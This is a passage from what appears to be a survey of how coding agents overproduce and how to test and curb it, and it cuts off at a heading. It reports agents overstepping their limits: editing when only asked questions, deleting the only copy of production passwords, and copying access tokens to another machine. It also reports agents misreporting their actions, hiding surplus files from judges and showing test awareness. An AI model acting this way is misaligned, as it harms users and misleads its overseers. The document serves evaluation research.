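An agent might learn to omit tests, error handling or documentation that the user needs, because the judge can spot a surplus file more easily than a missing one. The penalty for missing artifacts helps only if the judge can identify what the task requires. A developer could give the judge a list of requirements for each training task and plant small bugs to check whether the agent's tests catch them. Someone who has not seen the agent's work should write the list, since a judge that starts from the finished files may accept their gaps as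 normal.

If the judge penalizes each file, an agent can merge five reports into one or compress them into dense shorthand. The shorthand would fail Schellenberg's test of form if nobody else could read it. *One Bias After Another* also warns that reward models can favor information density over correctness, so a judge might reward a compact note that is wrong. The developer could test the note by giving it to a different model or a person, without access to the agent's conversation, and asking questions that the note should answer. Errors or a long reading time would count against the note.

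An agent could also put its surplus output in places the judge does not inspect, such as a temporary folder, a long code comment, the change history or its own stored memory. Comparing the whole working environment before and after the task would reveal most of this output. A protected log of the agent's commands would also show files it created and later deleted. Deleting a scratch script after the tests pass is good practice, so the judge should penalize hiding files, not deletion itself.

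Persuasive justifications may be the hardest problem, because expected use is partly open to argument. An agent could begin every summary by claiming that auditors or future maintainers will need it. The judge could ignore such claims unless the request or the project supports them, for example through a rule that requires an audit report. It should still read the user's original messages. Without them, it might treat the sentence about the website's wording, the only one worth keeping in the shipping example, as padding.

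## Testing whether an assistant holds back when it should

Most coding benchmarks can't detect overproduction, because every task needs a change and the tests check only whether the change works. A test of restraint also needs tasks where the right response is to do little or nothing. It should match these with tasks that call for a fuller response, or an assistant could score well by doing little.

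### When nothing needs changing

The simplest way to test whether an assistant holds back is to give it a report of a bug that somebody has already fixed. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of such tasks, FixedBench, for *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*. They took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, applied the developers' fix to each project, and gave the agent the original bug report. An agent passes if it leaves the program's code unchanged, though it may edit tests, comments and documentation.

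The five models made unneeded code changes in 35% to 65% of cases, even though the project's change history showed the fix. The wording of the request made a large difference. The table shows how often two of the models correctly left the code alone.

| Instruction added to the bug report | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
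| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, and make no changes if it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

With the last two instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognized in 79.5% and 81.0% of runs that the bug was already fixed, according to an AI judge that read the logs. The model often made an edit anyway, but it held back more often when the instruction made stopping an acceptable result.

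A user may also want only an answer. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through, and had an AI model continue as the user, asking only "how" and "why" questions. Kimi K3 edited files in 31 of the sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. In one session, the simulated user asked how feasible a change was, and DeepSeek replied that it had already made the change.

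Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026), in *Your Wish Is My Commit*, tested whether agents stop when a user keeps asking for more. They asked five models to refactor each of 60 Java programs (reorganize the code without changing what it does) ten times in a row, without saying what to improve. Most of the measurable improvement came in the first turn, but the agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 turns. On the 50 shorter programs, Claude Opus 4.8 first stopped after about three turns on average. As the requests continued, it resumed and changed 6.7 times as many lines as the original program contained.

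These edits are harder to call overproduction, because the user asked for them. The experiment measures whether a model sticks to its judgment that the code is finished. Jiang and colleagues also report that, on the longer programs, Claude Opus 4.8 edited the code in 71.7% of the turns in which it said no change was needed. They found those statements with a keyword search. When tuning the search, they counted a match as an error whenever the agent had edited something, so the figure doesn't show how many of these turns were real contradictions and how many were false matches.

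### When only a narrow change is wanted

Other tasks need some work but tempt the agent to do more. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a tidier folder. The folder holds two junk files, two project files and an old file with the only copy of some production passwords. The right response is to delete only the two junk files. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted all five, and an ordinary completion check would have passed the run because the junk was gone.

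Qu and colleagues wrote 500 such scenarios and checked each one before using it. A scripted cautious agent had to set off fewer traps than a scripted reckless one, and it had to be possible to complete the task without setting off any. A test of overproduction could use the same check, with one scripted agent that does only what the user asked and another that adds every plausible extra, and discard any task on which both get the same score.

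Spelling out the limits in the prompt can hide an assistant's tendency to overstep. In Claude Code, the model GLM-4.6 overstepped in none of 76 scenarios when the prompt listed what it was allowed to touch, and in 17.1% of them when the prompt left that out. In the full benchmark, which also varied the wording and the files, the difference was only 2.6 percentage points. The size of the effect evidently depends on the scenarios.

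The software around the model mattered more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, which asks the user before continuing. Across models, OpenHands completed slightly more tasks than Claude Code (74.8% against 69.9%), so its lower overstepping rate doesn't seem to come from doing less, although that rate excludes runs that timed out. Reports of a model's results should therefore include the product it ran in.

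*Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a case closer to over-editing. An agent working alone added a requested option in 24 lines and passed the hidden tests. When an AI reviewer joined the planning and asked what would happen if the user called a different function, the agent wrote 32 lines, including a method nobody had requested, and failed. The failure shows that the longer patch was wrong, but a correct patch of the same length might have been acceptable.

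An evaluator could build more tasks of this kind by taking a bug with a small fix and planting tempting flaws near it, such as a clumsy variable name, a duplicated function and an outdated comment. The grader would check separately whether the agent changed each one. In the matching task, the user would ask the agent to fix the bug and clean up the file, which would make the same edits correct.

### What developers report about their own models

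Recent system cards, in which developers describe a model's abilities and risks, report unrequested actions, mostly as examples. According to Lim and Neo's summary, Moonshot calls Kimi K3 excessively proactive, and OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 Sol copying access tokens to another machine to restart a stalled job when the user had asked it only to keep the job running. OpenAI and Anthropic found such cases by monitoring use inside their own companies, and outsiders can't repeat that monitoring.

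In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic says Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. These cases concern what a model is allowed to do more than how much it produces. In the Claude Opus 5 card, Anthropic says the model's answers tend to be too long in some conversations about reducing harm.

Anthropic's advice to developers describes overproduction more directly. *Prompting Claude Fable 5* mentions unrequested email drafts and backup branches, which are spare copies of a project in version control. *Prompting Claude Opus 5* warns that the model can expand the scope of a task and often writes longer reports and Markdown files than earlier models did. Neither guide includes figures on how often this happens. Both suggest instructions to limit it, so an evaluator could run the same tasks with and without those instructions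 to measure the default behavior and the instructions' effect.

### When the document already exists

The Fable 5 guide also suggests telling the model to update an existing note instead of creating a duplicate. No published benchmark appears to test whether models do this, so the test design here is a proposal.

Suppose the online shop from the free-shipping example has a page called "orders.md" that explains its shipping rules. The user asks an agent to fix the $50 bug and make sure the rule is documented. The evaluator prepares three versions of the project:

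- The page already states the rule correctly, so the agent should write nothing new.
- The page gives the wrong rule for a $50 order, so the agent should correct that line.
- The page doesn't exist, so the agent should write a short one.

The request is the same each time, so the agent has to check the existing documentation before it writes. The evaluator lists the facts a reader needs, such as the threshold and whether an order of exactly $50 qualifies, and the grader checks that the project's documentation states each fact once. The agent has written too little if a fact is missing and too much if it adds a second page with the same facts. A changelog entry would not count as a duplicate. A search for "shipping" should find the existing page, because otherwise the result will depend partly on whether the agent happens to come across it.

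### Pairing each task with one that needs more

Suppose a test has 50 tasks that need a change and 50 that don't. An assistant that never acts gets the second 50 right and scores 50% overall. One that always acts, and makes every needed change correctly, also scores 50%. The test should therefore report two error rates:

missed-work rate = tasks where a needed change is missing or wrong ÷ tasks that need a change

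needless-action rate = tasks with an unneeded change ÷ tasks that need none

| Assistant | Needed changes made | Tasks rightly left alone | Overall score | Missed-work rate | Needless-action rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never acts | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Always acts | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| A | 45 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 70% | 10% | 50% |
| B | 25 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 70% | 50% | 10% |

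A and B have the same overall score but would suit different teams. If 10 of every 100 bug reports are out of date, A makes 90 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.50 = 14 errors and B makes 90 × 0.50 + 10 × 0.10 = 46. If half the reports are out of date, each makes 30. Gloaguen and colleagues cite research in which duplicates made up as much as 49% of bug reports, so the mix can vary widely. With only 50 tasks of each kind, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. With FixedBench's 200 tasks, it would be about 7 points.

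*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair consists of a task the agent should carry out and a nearly identical one it should decline or ask about, for example because a detail is missing. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores 0%. An agent that acts at random with probability p gets at most p × (1 − p) of the pairs right, which is never more than 25%.

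On average, the 17 models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should carry out and correctly held back on 59.1% of those they should not. The two best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, got nearly the same share of pairs right (59.5% and 59.4%). Gemini was better at acting (90.5% against 76.5%) and Claude at holding back (79.0% against 65.4%), so a paired score doesn't replace the two separate rates. The agents had to stop because of missing information, contradictions, failed tools or danger, not because the work was unnecessary. The results therefore don't measure overproduction, but the same design would work for testing it.

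The matching task, where the assistant should act, has to closely resemble the one where it should hold back. Telling agents that they could stop did not clearly reduce the number of ordinary unfixed bugs they fixed. Gloaguen and colleagues then prepared 150 tasks in which a weaker model had left a faulty fix, so the code still needed work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left the code alone in 70.7% of these tasks with no added instruction, and in 81.3% when told it could stop. GPT-5.4 mini did so in 77.3% and 93.6%, respectively.

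Without the instruction, both models left faulty fixes alone more often than correct ones. The two sets of tasks were not identical, but the result suggests that much of the apparent restraint on FixedBench came from accepting the existing fix whether or not it was correct.

The needed and unneeded actions in a test should also look alike. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) had people supervise an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, 11 necessary and 7 excessive. Some purchases, messages and deletions were necessary and others were excessive, so a supervisor could not succeed by approving or blocking a whole category. A test for unrequested files should likewise include tasks that require a new Markdown file, or a model could pass by never writing one. *SWE Atlas* (2026) has refactoring tasks where a broad change is correct,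 and an agent fails if it leaves obsolete functions or unused imports behind.

### Setting the standard

FixedBench's standard is zero unneeded code edits, but developers make them too, as the code necessity scores of their patches show. For a fair baseline, developers should do the same tasks as the model, and graders should apply the same rules to both without knowing who did the work. If developers made needless edits in 10% of the tasks and a model did so in 40%, the model's rate would be 30 percentage points above the human baseline.

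Someone also has to decide which artifacts are unneeded. Lim and Neo's experience shows why one grader is not enough. A person checked ten of their AI judge's verdicts on the question-only sessions and agreed with seven. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Given how often the judge and the person each said yes, chance alone would produce about 46% agreement, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46) = 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. In all three disputed cases, the agent had edited only comments, Markdown or a context document. The judge's rules counted any edited file, but the person had not considered these edits important. Users complain about this kind of file, so a test has to settle how to count such files before grading starts. Qu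 and colleagues' automatic checks agreed better with a person (a kappa of 0.73 on 50 runs), probably because deleting a password file is less open to interpretation.

At least three people should apply the appraisal questions to each artifact independently. Suppose that, of 100 artifacts, all three people call 60 unneeded and 25 needed, and they disagree about the other 15. The evaluator should report that 60% to 75% were unneeded, because a majority vote would hide the disagreement.

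A follow-up can check the appraisers' judgments against later use of the files. Gao and Chen extracted 3,033 interactions with documentation from logs of real coding sessions, so recording when somebody opens a file is practical. An evaluator could return after three months and compare how often people and agents had opened the files that appraisers called needed and unneeded. But opening a file doesn't prove that it helped. For a stronger check, the evaluator could hide a random half of the files from later agents and compare how quickly and accurately the agents work with and without them.

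### How such a test can mislead

A grader who likes thorough reports may favor an assistant for writing one, so graders should examine the files before reading the assistant's closing message. That message may also be false. In 115 of Liu and colleagues' runs, the agent acted and then said it had held back, and the check of its actions caught 98 of these. But automatic checks also miss violations. In *ScopeBench* (2026), which gives agents the same 30 tasks with and without limits on what they may do, such checks found violations in 4.4% to 32.2% of runs, depending on the model. Adding an AI judge that read the whole run raised the range to 13.3% to 65.6%.

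A model may also behave better because it has noticed the test. Anthropic says in the Mythos 5 card that the model has significant awareness of being tested, which it doesn't always voice. *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi's commentary on an earlier system card, reports that suppressing such awareness inside the model modestly increased some kinds of misbehavior.

Building tests from real sessions may make them more realistic. When an AI judge compared Lim and Neo's continued sessions with genuine ones, it took the continued session for the real one 42% of the time, about the same as for the original sessions (43%), compared with 29% for invented scenarios. The models voiced suspicion in only 5 of 900 runs, though that count misses any suspicion they didn't voice.

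Some tasks have a single "right" scope that the agent can't know. FixedBench fails every code edit, including one that a maintainer might welcome. In their testing tasks, Do and colleagues let agents create a separate test script when they need one, but count temporary files as unrequested if the agent doesn't remove them before it finishes. Part of the 79% rate of unrequested files therefore probably reflects a failure to clean up. Instead, several developers could each describe the scope they would accept, and the grader could pass any response that fits one of the descriptions.

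An agent can leave files where the grader doesn't check, as it can when a judge scores it during training. FixedBench ignores files that don't contain code, so an agent that wrote five Markdown summaries and changed nothing else would get full credit for restraint. Qu and colleagues recorded the agent's commands, its use of built-in editing tools and the files before and after each run. A record of the commands alone would have missed edits made with the built-in tools.

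### What no published test covers

No published test appears to pair tasks where a document is needed with tasks where it would be redundant. None appears to have several people appraise each unrequested file, or to follow the files for weeks to see who uses them. Jiang and colleagues followed single programs through ten requests, but nobody seems to have measured how surplus files build up when many agents work on one project for months.

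## Instructing a deployed assistant and removing excess afterwards

A company that builds a product on another company's model usually can't retrain the model, but it can tell the model to do less, and it can remove surplus output before the user has to deal with it. Model developers publish sample instructions for this, though researchers have tested only a few kinds, mostly on small repairs.

### What developers report about their models

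Anthropic's guide to Claude Opus 5 warns about long files and widened tasks, and says the model's replies are longer than those of earlier Opus models. Lowering the effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks, doesn't reliably shorten what the user reads. The guide recommends simply asking the model to be brief and to give only a high-level summary unless the user asks for depth. If the system prompt is long, it suggests adding a short reminder near the end. Files need a separate instruction to match a document's length to the task and leave out filler and redundant summaries.

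Some excess comes from instructions written for older models. Opus 5 checks its own work without being told to, so a prompt that orders a final verification step makes it check too much. Anthropic says that deleting such orders saves tokens without lowering quality. Anthropic's general guide, *Prompting best practices*, gives similar advice about prompts that urge Claude Opus 4.6 to be thorough. That model already explores more before it starts work, and may pursue several lines of research that nobody asked for.

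Other Claude models can produce too little. Anthropic describes its latest models, except Opus 5, as less wordy by default, and says that Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 may write too few progress updates. Fable 5.1 also uses less formatting than earlier models, so an instruction against Markdown can remove structure that the content needs. Reusing an instruction written for one model could therefore make another model's replies uninformative. Anthropic's list of differences between Opus 5 and the newer Opus 5.5 doesn't mention the length of replies or files, so it is unclear whether Opus 5.5 still writes long ones.

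OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes similar habits in GPT-6 Astra, which tends toward detailed replies with lists and tables. On small coding tasks, it may write broader tests than the change requires. In a sample instruction, OpenAI tells it not to write tests that would only mirror the code when a change is reversible and low-impact. Astra is also more sensitive than earlier models to instructions in files such as AGENTS.md, so a forgotten line there asking for thorough documentation could counteract a request for brevity elsewhere. GPT-5.5 has a separate verbosity setting, which is medium by default, and OpenAI often recommends low for concise replies.

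Both companies can observe far more use of their models than outsiders can, but these guides don't report how often the behavior occurs or how much the sample instructions reduce it. Anthropic calls its request for brevity effective but gives no figure.

### Prohibitions, scope rules and matching the surroundings

An instruction can forbid particular outputs, limit the scope of the work, or require the model to follow a project's existing conventions. Each kind would have a different effect on the agent's fix for the free-shipping bug, which only required changing `total > 50` to `total >= 50`.

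Prohibitions are easy to check. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) quotes one from an older system prompt for Claude Code: "Don't create planning, decision, or analysis documents unless the user asks for them." This would prevent a planning document but not the backup copy or the unused helper module, which it doesn't name. A narrow ban can also lead to substitutes, as when a Cursor user forbade Markdown files and got .txt reports instead. It can also rule out something useful, since the Claude Code prompt limited comments to one short line, which Anthropic now considers wrong for some very complex code.

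Anthropic's sample scope rule for Opus 5 begins "Deliver what was asked, at the scope intended." Under the rule, a model that sees a better approach should mention it in a sentence and continue with the task as requested. The rule applies to the helper module without mentioning it specifically. It also requires the model to finish the whole task. But the agent still has to work out what the owner intended, and a regression test for a $50 order could reasonably fall inside or outside that scope.

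Claude Code's newer system prompt tells the model to "write code that reads like the surrounding code" and to match its comments, naming and style. Anthropic prefers this to a fixed rule because users and projects differ in how much documentation they want. The instruction applies only to code, but if a developer extended it to files, the agent would add a regression test where the project's earlier fixes had one and would not start a changelog where the project had none. It would also continue bad habits, such as adding another work summary to a folder with forty old ones.

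Anthropic advises developers to tell the model what to do rather than what to avoid, and to give the reason, because the model can generalize from an explanation. A developer could, for example, explain that a reviewer has to read every new file. OpenAI's sample instructions, by contrast, contain many prohibitions, including a list of stock phrases to avoid. Neither company reports comparing the two approaches on the same tasks.

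### The cut to Claude Code's system prompt

On July 24, 2026, Anthropic reported that it had shortened Claude Code's system prompt by more than 80% for its newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's coding evaluations showed "no measurable loss." The replaced text included the rule against unrequested planning documents.

Anthropic explains that the old rules were meant to prevent the worst mistakes of earlier models, which often wrote incorrect comments. Newer models have better judgment, and the rules had begun to conflict with other instructions. In transcripts of its own staff using the model, a single request could tell it both to document as appropriate and not to add comments. The model could usually work out what the user wanted, but needed more reasoning to do it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* similarly warns that older prompts often specify the process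 in too much detail, and recommends shorter prompts that describe the desired outcome.

The result doesn't rule out an increase in unneeded files from Claude Code, because Anthropic doesn't say whether its evaluations count them. If they don't, an agent could leave five summaries after every repair without lowering its score. Anthropic also says that Opus 5, one of the models that no longer has the ban, often writes longer files than earlier models.

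The prompt also became shorter because some instructions moved elsewhere. Guidance on code review and verification is now in separate files that Claude Code loads when needed, and instructions for using tools are now in the tools' descriptions. The model may therefore still receive much of the old guidance during a task.

To test how the prompt affects restraint, Anthropic could run one model on the same tasks with the old prompt and the new one, then compare how many unrequested files it creates and how much of its code is necessary. A third run that adds back only the ban on planning documents to the new prompt would show the effect of that sentence.

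### Asking for smaller edits

Zhu and colleagues tested one extra clause on their 400 small repair tasks. They added "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the end of their usual request and left the rest of the prompt unchanged.

Across 50 model settings, the clause reduced the average excess edit distance by about a third, from 0.195 to 0.131, and the excess fell in every setting. The share of repairs that passed the tests rose by 2.3 percentage points to 83.7%, with gains in 40 of the 50 settings. The reduction in excess was generally largest for the models that edited most. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5.5's excess fell from 0.299 to 0.157, and Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 0.070 to 0.056. Even with the clause, GPT-5.5 had more than twice the excess that Claude had without it, so choosing a different model could matter more than changing the prompt.

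The team also compared several wordings on one model, Qwen3-14B.

| Request | Repairs that passed | Excess edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 79.0% | 0.123 |
| Keep as much of the original code as possible | 80.3% | 0.074 |
| Locate the bug, then fix it | 81.3% | 0.050 |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 80.8% | 0.035 |
| Stay within three edited lines | 79.3% | 0.024 |

The pass rates differ by at most nine tasks out of 400, so the table is better evidence of the edits' size than of their correctness. The three-line limit worked well partly because none of the minimal fixes changed more than two lines. If the right fix took twenty lines, the agent would have to break the limit or leave the repair incomplete. A developer therefore needs to know roughly how large the answer should be to set a safe limit.

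The request to change less also produced more working repairs. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the clause leads a model to treat the existing code as evidence of what the programmer wanted, rather than as a draft to improve. The task design probably helped too, because they planted each bug in a correct function, so keeping the surrounding code was always safe. In a real project, the surrounding code may contribute to the bug.

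### Why the request may do less in a whole project

Luo and colleagues found little evidence that asking for small patches works in full software projects. They sorted the 28 repair systems in their study by whether the systems' prompts made this request. On average, systems with an explicit request changed 209% more lines than the developers did, systems with no request changed 191% more, and systems whose prompts only hinted at small patches changed 50% more. They conclude that a system's design affects patch size far more than the wording of its prompt does.

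However, the systems also differed in their models and tools, and some teams may have asked for small patches because their systems were producing large ones. Luo and colleagues describe the results as associations. Their task-by-task comparison finds a small difference between systems with an explicit request and those without one, but they don't report its direction. The study therefore can't show what would happen if a team added the request to its prompt and changed nothing else.

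The request may still have less effect in a full project. In Zhu and colleagues' tasks, a model returned a single function, so it could overproduce mainly by rewriting or adding lines there. An agent in a project can preserve all the original code and still add tests, scripts and documents. Its code may also contain less to remove, since Goel and colleagues found that agents' code was about as necessary as developers'. The request could also lose effect over a long task, because an agent may take many steps between reading it and making the last edit. Anthropic says its earlier models could be more likely to follow instructions near the end of their context window than near the start.

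Instructions can nevertheless change what an agent does in a full project. In Gloaguen and colleagues' tests on already fixed bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly left the code alone more often when told to make no changes if the bug was gone. This instruction may be easier to follow than a general request for small changes because it describes a specific situation and the right response to it. But the model also left more faulty fixes in place when told that it could stop.

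### Removing unneeded code from a finished patch

An instruction to hold back can also suppress useful output. Anthropic warns that if a prompt tells Opus 5 to report only serious problems in a code review, the model may follow that instruction literally and report less. Anthropic recommends asking for every problem and filtering the list in a second step. The same approach can work for writing code, if the filter can identify what is unneeded.

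Goel and colleagues tried three methods of cleaning up patches that had solved tasks from SWE-bench Verified. None of the three methods used the tests that check whether the requested fix works, because a deployed agent would not have them.

The simplest method was to stop the agent as soon as all of its own tests passed. This reduced the number of code pieces in 3,031 patches only from 7,419 to 7,269, because most of the unneeded code was already there when the tests first passed.

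The second was a self-audit. A model received the original request and its own finished patch, or sometimes a closely related model's patch. The model had to justify every change and drop any it couldn't justify.

In the third, test-based pruning, a program undid one piece of code at a time and left it out if the agent's tests and the project's existing tests all still passed.

The team then checked the removals against their main study's stricter standard, which also compares the program's behavior with the developer's version. In the table, precision is the share of removed pieces that were unneeded, and recall is the share of unneeded pieces that the method removed. The fourth column is calculated from precision and recall.

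| Method | Precision | Recall | Needed pieces removed per 100 unneeded pieces in the patches | Patches that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | 65.7% | 35.5% | 19 | 98.2% |
| Test-based pruning | 46.3% | 67.3% | 78 | 89.1% |
| Only removals that both methods chose | 67.7% | 27.1% | 13 | 98.3% |

For every 100 unneeded pieces, the audit would remove about 36 of them, along with 19 needed ones. Pruning would remove 67 unneeded pieces and 78 needed ones. The comparison is rough because the audit covered 6,345 patches, while pruning was possible on only 2,495. Most of the other patches came from runs with no test command that the program could rerun separately. Combining the two methods was barely more precise than the audit alone and found even less of the excess.

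The 89.1% figure makes pruning look safer than it is. The program never removed a patch's last piece of code, so it could not change the 1,468 of 2,495 patches that had only one piece. The roughly 270 broken patches must all have been among the other 1,027, so pruning broke about one in four of the patches it could change.

Most of the needed code that pruning removed did something that neither the agent's tests nor the project's existing tests checked. When the program used only the existing tests, its precision fell to 22%, and 80% of the patches still worked. In the shipping bug, for example, if no existing test includes a $50 order, the code passes every test even after ">=" is changed back to ">", so the program would treat the fix as unneeded. The agent's regression test prevents this. Telling agents not to write tests would therefore make later pruning less reliable.

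The audit did not need tests, and the models showed some ability to identify code that nobody had requested. Goel and colleagues examined the pieces of code that the task's tests did not require. The models dropped 40.5% of the pieces that changed the program in a way the developer's version did not, but only 14.7% of those that behaved like the developer's version. The audit may have left so much unneeded code in place because a model can usually produce a reason for an extra check, especially one it wrote itself.

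### Rewriting the patch more concisely

A model can also rewrite a finished patch instead of deleting pieces of it. Luo and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 patches from four repair systems, with the original bug reports and relevant code, and asked for more concise versions. The patches became much smaller. OpenHands' patches, for example, went from 127% larger than the developers' to 8% larger. But each system lost 29 to 44 of its solved tasks, or 8% to 15%. A prompt can therefore shrink patches in full projects, at least after the agent has finished, but the smaller patches are less reliable.

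The team then trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, for this job. Many of its training examples paired a concise developer patch with a version that GPT-5.2 had inflated for the purpose. Others were patches that were already concise, which taught the model to leave such patches unchanged.

Across the four systems, the trained model reduced the average patch from 242% larger than the developers' to 4% larger. The net change in the number of solved tasks ranged from −4 to +24. For the system SWE-agent, the rewriting fixed 43 patches that had failed but broke 19 that had worked.

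After learning from examples alone, the model cut so much that the systems solved an average of only 276 tasks each. A second stage used direct preference optimization to teach it to prefer the concise developer patches to its own larger rewrites, and raised the average to 332. Luo and colleagues also tried keeping the original patch whenever the rewritten one failed the tests, which prevented any loss of solved tasks. However, they used the benchmark's own tests, so a deployed agent with weaker tests would not have the same protection.

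### Choosing a method

The self-audit is better when a product will use the cleaned patch without anyone checking it, or when the project has few tests. It leaves most of the excess but seldom breaks a working repair. Pruning makes more sense when the tests are thorough and someone will review the result. Even then, having the program mark pieces for the reviewer would be safer than having it delete them, since more than half of the pieces it removed were needed.

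Pruning also takes longer as patches grow, because it reruns the tests for each piece of code. Goel and colleagues' patches for the longer DeepSWE tasks averaged about 28 pieces, including tests and documentation. The clean-up experiments did not cover those tasks.

The experiments also covered only the removal of code, not the summary files that users complain about. Removing a document rarely makes a test fail, so test-based pruning would delete a page the user had requested as readily as a redundant summary. An audit could tell them apart, but it would need a different criterion from the one in the prompt published by Goel and colleagues, which requires an explanation of why each change is "required to resolve the issue." An audit using that standard would remove both the shop's changelog entry and the note about its website's wording, although each has a later use.

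For documents, the product could instead list the files the agent created and ask it who would use each one and when. The agent could move anything worth keeping into the commit message or an existing page, and delete the rest under the team's retention schedule. The product should let the agent delete only files it created during the task. Otherwise, clean-up could repeat the mistake in Qu and colleagues' example, where an agent tidying a folder deleted the only copy of some production passwords.

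## Deciding what an agent's notes and memory keep

Context files and agent memory both hold notes for later agents. Agents read context files at the start of every session but usually search memory only when they need it, so a line in a context file needs a stronger justification than a note in memory.

### Whether context files help

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents the same tasks with no context file, with a file generated by the command the agent's maker recommends, and with the file the project's developers had added. The popular projects in SWE-bench have no context files, so the team built CtxBench, which has 138 Python tasks from 12 lesser-known projects that do. The table shows how often the agents' changes passed the tests.

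| Model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |
| Average | 59.6% | 57.8% | 62.0% |

Neither kind of file changed the success rate by a statistically significant amount compared with no file, although developers' files did significantly better than generated ones. On 300 SWE-bench tasks, generated files changed the average success rate by about half a percentage point. Costs rose significantly, by 20% on SWE-bench and 23% on CtxBench with generated files, and by just under 20% with developers' files.

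*Evaluating AGENTS.md* goes further in its abstract for the 2026 ICLR conference, stating that context files tend to reduce success. Its detailed results support only the weaker conclusion that the files don't reliably increase it.

The files changed what the agents did. Agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the extra cost. Project overviews, which most generated files contain, did not help agents find the relevant code sooner.

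Generated files did help when the researchers deleted all other documentation, raising success by 2.7% on average. This fits Schellenberg's test of uniqueness, since a summary of existing documentation is useful mainly when that documentation is missing. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting context files to instructions that agents can't find elsewhere in the project. Their tests checked only whether the code worked, so they would miss other benefits, such as code that follows the project's naming conventions.

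*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no measurable effect on success, in 288 runs with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 53.3% of the time without a context file and 55.6% with one, while GPT-5.5 passed 58.8% without and 56.9% with. The experiment used only 17 tasks, so it would often have missed even a large effect. When Khatri examined failures that came close to passing, the cause was usually faulty code rather than a missing fact about the project.

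A warning in one project's file that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes did seem to save time. With the warning, Claude ran the full suite 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7 and finished about 24% sooner. This result comes from five tasks and did not appear with GPT-5.5, but a line like this might justify its place because it is short and an agent would otherwise learn the fact only by losing the time.

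### Common problems in context files

Many context files contain much more than that. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) examined the files of 100 popular open-source projects and found at least one of six problems in 91 of them. An AI model looked for four of the problems, and a researcher checked each case it flagged. The table gives the number of files with each problem, and for those four it counts only the cases the researcher confirmed.

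| Problem | Files |
|---|---|
| Repeats rules that an automatic checking or formatting tool already enforces | 58 |
| Has 200 lines or more | 42 |
| Includes instructions that only a few tasks need | 29 |
| Has not changed since somebody created it | 24 |
| Contains contradictory instructions | 16 |
| Points to another document without explaining what it is for | 14 |

The 24 unchanged files belonged to active projects. All of those projects had changed since the file appeared, two of them more than 1,500 times. In one of the contradictory files, two sections specified different folders for new components, so no agent could follow both.

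Dos Santos and colleagues took their list of problems from 14 advice articles and did not test whether each problem makes agents perform worse. The evidence on length is mixed. Gloaguen and colleagues found no clear relationship between a file's length and success or cost, but their longest file had about 2,000 words, while the longest in this survey had 1,477 lines.

### What a context file costs over time

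A 3,000-token context file adds 600,000 tokens over 200 sessions if it is counted once per session. At an illustrative $3 per million tokens, that costs $1.80. The real cost is higher because an agent resends its whole context to the model at every step, although providers usually charge much less for repeated text.

The extra work an agent does because of a file can cost more than reading the file itself. Files written by developers raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's average cost on CtxBench from $1.15 to $1.30 per task, an increase of $30 over 200 tasks. Those files averaged only 641 words, so most of the increase probably came from extra tests and searches.

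A team can reduce both problems by moving specialized instructions into files that agents open only when they need them. Suppose 500 of the 3,000 tokens apply to every session and the other 2,500 apply to one in ten. The total falls to 500 × 200 + 2,500 × 20 = 150,000 tokens, a quarter of the original.

The team can also remove one section at a time and rerun a set of past tasks. Gloaguen and colleagues did this with generated files and GPT-5.2. Removing the instructions about testing cut the average cost on CtxBench from $0.47 to $0.37 without significantly changing success. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends measuring context files and maintaining them like any other configuration.

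### Anthropic's rules and Claude Code's automatic notes

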